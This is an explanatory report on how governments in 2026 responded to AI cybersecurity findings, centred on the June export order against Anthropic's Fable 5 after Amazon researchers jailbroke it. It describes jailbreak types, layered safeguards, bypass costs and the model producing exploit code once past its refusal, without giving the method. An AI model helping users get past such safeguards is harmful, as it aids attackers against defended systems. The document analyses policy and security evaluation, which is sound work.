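# Whether government responses to AI security findings match the evidence: how experts and officials assess the risk

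## What a security finding is and who judges it

In 2026 governments began to act on reports that advanced AI models could find and exploit flaws in software, or that users could use prompts to get around the safeguards meant to prevent this. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using new models from the American AI developer Anthropic. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, no government body had used such export powers against an AI model before. Many practitioners (people who find, fix or defend against software flaws for a living) said the response went well beyond what the reports showed. Officials answered that waiting for proof was more dangerous than acting without it.

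A security finding is a reported result that an AI model can do something dangerous, or that someone can get around the safeguards that prevent this.

### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a good example of a finding about capability. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Claude Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from general release because of its skill at computer security. The testers gave it two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, it has to chain many steps together to attack a whole simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance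 to control of a company's network, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked some of the protective software common on real networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already got into. It could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

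Findings about safeguards need a different kind of test. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the layers of protection around Claude Fable 5, the model it released to the public in June. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse.

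A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as looking for flaws in a piece of code, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, such as finding flaws, writing attack code and taking over networks. Anthropic also classes some jailbreaks as minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a jailbreak is minor if it mostly unlocks only those requests. On 30 June Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. That judgement suited its commercial interest, and CNAS had written four days earlier that the severity was still in dispute.

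Testers can also estimate how much it would cost to break a model's safeguards. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tried under identical conditions to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and worked out what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost was under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

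How much harm a broken safeguard can cause depends on what the model can do. A universal jailbreak of a model that is weak at computer security gives an attacker little help with a cyberattack.

### From a flaw to harm

Most findings stop well short of harm. For a test result to lead to a damaged hospital or bank, someone has to identify a flaw, confirm it, turn it into an exploit, use the exploit against a defended target, and cause damage there. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might use, and an exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses it to do harm.

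In a hypothetical case, a program that clinics use to book appointments reserves memory for 64 characters of a patient's name but never checks the name's length, so a longer name overflows into neighbouring memory. A model reads the code and reports the flaw.

To confirm the finding, someone has to run the program and send it a name of 65 characters or more. The program might not crash, for example because the web form in front of it cuts every name at 40 characters. If it does crash, the vulnerability is real, but a crash only takes the booking page down for a minute. To take control of the machine, an attacker has to craft a name whose overflow the computer will run as instructions. Modern operating systems randomize the layout of memory to prevent this, so the attacker probably needs a second flaw that reveals the layout.

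An attacker who breaks into a private copy of the program may still fail against a real clinic. By then the clinic may have installed a fix, or it may keep the program behind a login or run monitoring software that cuts the connection. An attacker who does get in may find only a list of appointment times that was backed up the night before, or may find that the machine connects to medical records, which the attacker can steal or lock.

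Some made-up odds show how much each piece of evidence changes the estimated risk. Suppose 80% of such reports survive confirmation, 30% of confirmed flaws yield an exploit, 20% of exploits get past a real clinic's defences, and half of the break-ins do serious damage. A newly reported flaw then has a 2.4% chance of leading to serious damage (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). Confirming the flaw raises that chance to only 3%, a working exploit raises it to 10%, and a successful break-in raises it to 50%. So a tester can be right about the flaw and still have shown very little about harm to patients.

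The flaws Anthropic publicised in April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), are at different points along this path. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, together gave complete control of a machine, but only to someone who already had an ordinary user's access. The maintainers had patched them all before Anthropic published.

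Many flaws can still add up to a serious risk, however, even if each one is unlikely to cause serious damage. At 2.4% each, a thousand flaws would produce 24 cases of serious damage, and Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. The odds can also rise, because a model that is good at finding flaws may also be good at writing exploits, and because an attack on a badly defended target is more likely to get past the step where most attacks would otherwise fail. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support, made the point about badly defended targets to a House of Representatives subcommittee in June. In his testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he argued that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were once not worth a skilled attacker's effort, and that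 automation is likely to change this.

### Uplift, calibration and proportionality

The odds above leave out what the attacker could have done without the model. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available. If a free scanning program also spots the long-name flaw, the model's uplift at that step is close to zero, however bad the damage might be. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, describes such studies as measuring a user's ability against a "status quo" such as internet access. The result can depend on which status quo researchers choose, because a model may provide a lot of uplift over a search engine but almost none over last year's models.

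Anthropic and its partners built the same idea into a draft scale for jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different attack tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could come by it. Anthropic gave as its reason that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, which was true, though the company had just lost more than two weeks of sales to a government that acted. Official guidance on measuring uplift came later still. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency within the Commerce Department, opened a draft for comment only in late November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's official term for AI since the autumn.)

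Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. An official who gives ten warnings at 90% confidence, nine of which come true, is well calibrated. A single outcome rarely shows how well calibrated someone is. If someone puts the chance of a disaster this year at 10%, a year without one does little to refute the warning.

Proportionality means matching how disruptive a response is to the strength of the evidence and the size of the danger. An unconfirmed report about the booking program justifies asking its maker to check the code, which takes an afternoon. Ordering every clinic to switch the program off would cancel thousands of appointments, so it requires better evidence or a much worse danger.

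### Where a response can part from the evidence

A government's response can fail to match the evidence because someone's claim about a test doesn't match its result, because an official believes something different from the claim, or because the response doesn't fit the official's belief.

A claim goes further than the test supports when a tester crashes the booking program on a laptop and a press release announces that AI can take over clinics. NIST has complained that some AI evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting". Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. It does not require bad faith, since leaving the test conditions out of a summary is enough to cause it.

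A careful claim can lose its qualifications before it reaches an official. A one-page briefing from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) told legislators that models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. Tests support each part of that sentence, but it omits the undefended networks used in testing, and a legislator who reads only the briefing would not know about them. Officials can also underestimate what models can do. Meserole told the subcommittee that policymakers had been largely unaware of how steadily these skills were improving. Someone who has missed two years of a trend is likely to underrate the danger during those years and then mistake the next result for a sudden leap.

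An official may also fully understand a finding but respond badly because the available powers don't suit it. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that a government without technical staff and procedures prepared in advance may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing when it faces a new capability. They also argue for building up the American testing body. Phillips-Robins has a past stake in that body because he advised the previous commerce secretary, whose department housed it.

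The errors can offset each other. If a sceptical minister discounts an overstated claim, the response may be roughly right, so a sensible response is weak evidence that anyone judged the finding well.

### Who assesses findings and who decides

Developers see the most evidence because they have the model without its safeguards, records of how people use it, and reports of jailbreaks. But they also sell the model, and outsiders often cannot check their claims about it. For many of the flaws Mythos Preview found, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let others verify later that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April. This keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before it is fixed, but readers had to take most of the "thousands" of flaws on trust.

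In the United States the main civilian assessor is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to NIST. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call it the government's deepest store of AI expertise. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, ExecutiveGov reported, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An outside researcher can seldom get either. But CAISI works through voluntary agreements, so it sees what developers choose to show it, and its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers unclassified evaluations. (The long title is CAISI's new name.)

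UK AISI does similar work in Britain. It has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 using its own tests, so it can compare new models with older ones on the same tasks. It publishes many of its results. The National Cyber Security Centre, also part of the government, advises organisations on defence.

Intelligence agencies know things that no laboratory test can reveal, such as what hostile states are trying to do and which targets they have already broken into. Few outsiders can check the agencies' assessments. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that these agencies tend towards secrecy and central control, and struggle to adapt to technology that private companies develop.

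Practitioners outside government know the later steps from flaw to harm: how fast companies install fixes, what monitoring catches, and which flaws attackers bother to use. But many have never used the strongest models without safeguards. Channels for reporting jailbreaks are also patchy. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The article credits Anthropic for a Fable 5 programme that lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, but notes that the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks and pays nothing.

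Few of these people make policy decisions. The testers and analysts in government are expert officials, meaning employees whose job is technical work on AI or computer security. Most decisions are made by non-expert officials, such as ministers, White House staff, legislators and administrators, who act on technical findings without the relevant training. They see things the testers do not, including the legal powers available, the reactions of allies and the costs to the rest of the economy, but they usually get the findings as summaries. Their reasons for a decision may also have little to do with danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that when the White House reportedly held up wider access to Mythos, officials cited a shortage of computing power as one important reason.

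Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work among US agencies. It calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not name it among those the NSA director consults about a particular model. Developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find and validate vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, which would let the government judge for itself whether reported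 flaws are real.

### Chronology, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected companies and software maintainers.
- **5 May:** CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- **13 May:** UK AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Shah (2026) covered in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.
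- **22 May:** Politico published a leaked draft of the executive order, nearly identical to the final text according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).
- **2 June:** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department issued its export control order, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.
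- **26 June:** The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department revoked the order, which Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, lists as an export ban.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.
- **By 3 July:** Anthropic published its draft scale for jailbreaks, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.
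- **29 July:** FAR.AI published its comparison of four models' safeguards.
- **By 30 September:** Heads of large AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact and Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).
- **6 October:** Anthropic widened access to its strongest models, with fewer blocks, for security professionals who qualify.
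- **10 November:** The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the scores practitioners give software flaws, was the subject of Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).
- **24 November:** NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance for measuring uplift.
- **December:** The comment period was still running, with a closing date of 22 February 2027.

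## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order that took the model offline worldwide. Officials were reacting to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to do something Anthropic meant it to refuse. Anthropic accepts that this happened. The dispute is over how dangerous it was and how the company behaved when officials called. Most press accounts of those calls rely on unnamed people who have a stake in the dispute.

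### From the launch to the shutdown

Only Fable 5's extra safeguards keep the public from using the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch on 9 June without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and said it had received explicit approval, a claim that rests on the company's word.

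Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The company was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and officials were unhappy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

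Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had researchers stress-testing Fable 5 that week. They documented a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber skills of every leading developer's models. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, the government was already looking for problems with the model. Amazon has declined to give details.

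At least five other companies, which the press accounts do not name, called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The five companies may have made independent findings, which would considerably strengthen the government's case, or they may have called out of concern about the same jailbreak.

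On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other senior officials to discuss a response. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removes all the safeguards. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", a senior White House official told Politico.

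The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, until further notice, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg reporters saw a copy, and *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave no reason for the order. He cited legal powers, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identifies as a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a rule about technology that might reach a foreign military's intelligence services.

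US export law counts giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered non-citizens living in the country, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The government apparently wanted the models taken offline. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that was the goal. If that account is right, officials used a rule about foreign access to recall the models for all users.

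### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's report is not public. The two detailed accounts of its contents come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request. She has long experience with the reporting of software flaws, helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking tools, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

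In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first. After getting past the refusal, the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing patches. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had reported no new vulnerabilities in real software.

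Known and planted flaws are a sensible choice for testing a safeguard because the tester can check the model's answers, but they are a poor way to show that the model can find new flaws. The researchers got Fable 5 to do work it had refused to do, and Anthropic itself later described the method as a way of bypassing its safeguards. Moussouris said that defenders make such requests every day and called the behaviour "the model working as intended". She goes too far in saying it was not a bypass, but she has a better point that the work the researchers unlocked was ordinary.

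Anthropic's own account of what the technique found changed during June. On 12 June the company wrote that it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe much the same findings, since a script that checks a patch often has to trigger the flaw. But people who read only the first statement would not have learned from it that the model had produced an exploit.

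By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities from the report that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic lists could reproduce the single exploit: those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

This is good evidence that the uplift Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. Anyone who wanted those flaws or that exploit could have got them from another model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and didn't report the number of attempts or the success rates, so outsiders cannot judge how reliably the weaker models succeeded. But Amazon helped review the evidence and the government was also working from the report, so both could have objected if the comparison was wrong.

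The retests do not show what else the method might have unlocked. Strong and weak models will perform alike on a task easy enough for Haiku 4.5, but officials were worried about tasks on which they differ. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If that is the concern, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because bypassing its safeguards would not give anyone a Mythos-class model.

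Anthropic says the technique reached only low-risk work that it blocks as a precaution, and did not expose "any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That is plausible, because the requests Moussouris describes were defensive and far from a complete attack. To settle the question, someone would have to try the technique on a task that only a Mythos-class model can do, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack, and see whether the safeguards hold. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a test. In FAR.AI's later comparison, Fable 5 withstood the attempts to break it, but Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then, so the result is weak evidence about what they would have stopped on 12 June.

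### Two accounts of the calls

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which Sacks says he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. His account is therefore at least partly second-hand. He wrote that Anthropic had turned down a "reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

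| Point in dispute | Sacks and unnamed officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened Mythos's full cyber abilities, in the version Fox Business reports. Sacks argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. | It was narrow, it exposed minor flaws, and other public models could find them without a bypass. |
| What did officials ask for? | They asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and spent hours "begging" it to cooperate. | They demanded that it take the models down within 90 minutes. |
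| What evidence did they give? | They felt they had "proof" after the NSA's review, a White House official told Politico. | They gave only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak. |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It said this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. | It never refused to fix anything. |

The accounts of the timing are mostly compatible. Lutnick's letter arrived more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call and nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline, so Anthropic could have received an ultimatum and officials could still have spent hours trying to persuade it. But an official told Axios that the talks had gone on for hours early on Friday, which conflicts with what a person close to Anthropic told Politico, that officials first asked for Amodei around noon. Accounts also differ on whether he was away at a wellness retreat, a claim an Anthropic spokesperson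 called "absolutely false".

Whether Anthropic refused depends on what officials asked for. According to the senior White House official, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. If officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn that afternoon, he turned them down. But asking for time was reasonable if they wanted the jailbreak fixed, because a fix means training and testing a new classifier, and Anthropic needed up to 18 days to produce one that satisfied the government. The deadline was 90 minutes, so a demand to "fix or withdraw" the model was probably a demand to withdraw it.

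Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is fair but incomplete. The government gave the company no document explaining its concern. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and on the day of the order Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company therefore knew roughly what the finding was, but not why officials thought it so serious or whether they had other evidence.

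Officials also gave a reason that had little to do with the jailbreak. "The crux of the issue was the lack of seriousness," one person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico, adding that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Amodei's manner on the phone is not evidence of what the jailbreak could do, though a government might reasonably worry about a company that brushes off a warning about a dangerous system, particularly if Amodei had compared the technology to a nuclear bomb, as White House officials said.

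The public record is one-sided on both Amazon's report and Anthropic's conduct. The technical description of the report comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose. The claim that Anthropic was reckless comes from Sacks and unnamed officials, and Anthropic's denials about the calls also come mostly from unnamed people.

### Who decided, and on whose advice

Lutnick issued the order, and a US official told Axios that he did so at President Trump's direction. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Trump signed off, according to the Washington Examiner. Bessent and Cairncross pressed the case on the calls. The other participants Politico names were White House staff and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. None of them had a job testing AI systems, so they depended on others' technical judgement.

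White House officials asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities, and the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). This confirmed the part of the finding that Anthropic disputed least. The company conceded that people could get past some of its safeguards but denied that this had exposed anything dangerous. The NSA had about a day, and it is unclear from press accounts whether it reproduced Amazon's result, tried harder tasks or only read the report. The agency had also reportedly pushed for export controls before the launch. It may have known something that outsiders did not, or it may have been quick to accept evidence for a step it already favoured.

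No public source establishes whether anyone consulted CAISI before the order, though CAISI is part of the department that issued it. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a House hearing in July, Kessler denied that the order "was based on a phone call" and said it came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was a job for another part of the department, and named CAISI. He may have meant that CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before 12 June, or only that such assessments were CAISI's responsibility. In the press accounts, CAISI's researchers first appear in the discussions on 15 June, when they met Anthropic's staff at the Commerce Department.

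Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but the government does not need their approval to send an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it must now apply for a licence.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The legal powers in Lutnick's letter concern technology reaching a foreign military's spies, so they would fit this suspicion better than they fit a jailbreak. Such access would also make the order easier to defend than the Amazon report alone does, because a hostile group would already have the model. But the source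 did not explain how the White House had learned of this or which organisation was involved, and an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

Outsiders cannot check any of this because the evidence remains unpublished, including Amazon's report, the NSA's review, the government's own tests, whatever the other five companies reported, and the grounds for suspecting Chinese access. The government did not publish the order either, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so the public knows its wording from copies that reporters saw. Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it. But officials could have described how severe the finding was without describing the method. In August, a senators' letter released by Sen.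 Gillibrand's office (2026) still called the reason for the order "an undisclosed national security concern".

### How the order ended

The talks on 15 June ended without a deal. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, though many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no known technique can provide this. About 100 practitioners signed an open letter asking for the models back. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, wanted to show that it had already resolved everything. CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made further changes, which the agency heads gradually approved.

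Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could see who would be using it, whereas anyone could use Fable 5.

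On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He told Anthropic that he was doing so after it had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cites a copy seen by Reuters. In public he referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. He did not explain what the evaluation had found, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The terms are mostly promises about future conduct, so they reveal little about how dangerous the government considered the original jailbreak.

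The known technical change is a new classifier, which Anthropic reported blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the few remaining cases, it said, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the department's own experts had a much better opinion of them than the order implied. However, this is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's view. It also seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI had found the first changes inadequate, although a tester could think the safeguards were strong overall and still want one gap closed.

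Sacks had predicted that Anthropic could easily resolve the issue. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure supports Sacks, but it covers only one technique, not variations on it. Moussouris was right about the side effects, because the classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5's users then get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors over the following weeks but did not say how common they were, so the harm is hard to weigh against the benefit.

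The benefit is also unclear. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. A blocked attacker could therefore still get the results in Amazon's report, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. The classifier makes a real difference to security only if the technique could have got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did.

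## The view that officials overreact

Many practitioners think that models such as Mythos are a real advance, and that governments have still reacted to a danger nobody has demonstrated. Their case runs roughly like this:

1. Most findings show a model spotting a flaw or writing code that demonstrates it. An attacker still has to get past a real target's defences and do damage there, and most attempts would fail on the way.
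2. Other models and older tools can do much of the same work, so taking away one model barely slows an attacker.
3. Defenders already know about more flaws than they can fix, so finding flaws faster changes less than it appears to.
4. Defenders use the same models to repair software. A restriction binds them, while criminals and hostile states carry on with whatever else they have.
5. Officials miss this because they don't know how attacks and repairs work in practice, and so they treat a test result as if it were an attack.

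The argument is much stronger against the June order than against what governments did in the spring.

### The reaction to Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to a meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and called it appropriate. Two weeks later, Kevin Warsh, the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, told senators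 that the Fed should be forward-looking about such models, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026).

Officials in several countries met banks, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models. On 20 May, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) gave the sceptics' view its widest coverage. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that nothing known about how its abilities would work in practice justified the response. Reuters quoted five people, one of them unnamed, so the analysis shows that some practitioners held this view but not how many.

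Little that governments had done by then looks excessive. The bank meeting took a few hours of the executives' time, and Reuters reported on 12 May that bank IT staff were working to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems. The rules the White House was considering became the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. Bessent told a Senate hearing on 3 June that the order balanced innovation and safety well and denied that the White House had weakened earlier drafts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Until June, the practitioners' complaint applied mainly to how people talked about Mythos.

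### Senator Warner and the classified systems

The clearest example of an official misreading a finding came on 11 June, the day before the export control order. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours, not weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

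On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run an authorised test through Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

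On the made-up odds for the clinic's booking program, a break-in is about twenty times as likely as a newly reported flaw to lead to serious damage, so Warner's wording made the result sound that much more dangerous than the official's did. The testers also had authorized access, while a foreign attacker would first need a way in, because classified networks are generally cut off from the public internet.

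The correction also has weaknesses. The official said only that finding the flaws within hours is different from exploiting them within hours, which leaves open whether Mythos exploited them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that the account comes from a single unnamed person. A government also has an obvious reason to play down flaws in its most secret networks. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody has published what Rudd told Warner, so Rudd may have been the one who exaggerated. He came to the NSA from special operations, not from intelligence or cyber work, according to *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) on the security blog The CyberSec Guru.

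The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but a week later people on social media were posting that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces how the claim grew. The Economist article's author, Shashank Joshi, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats.

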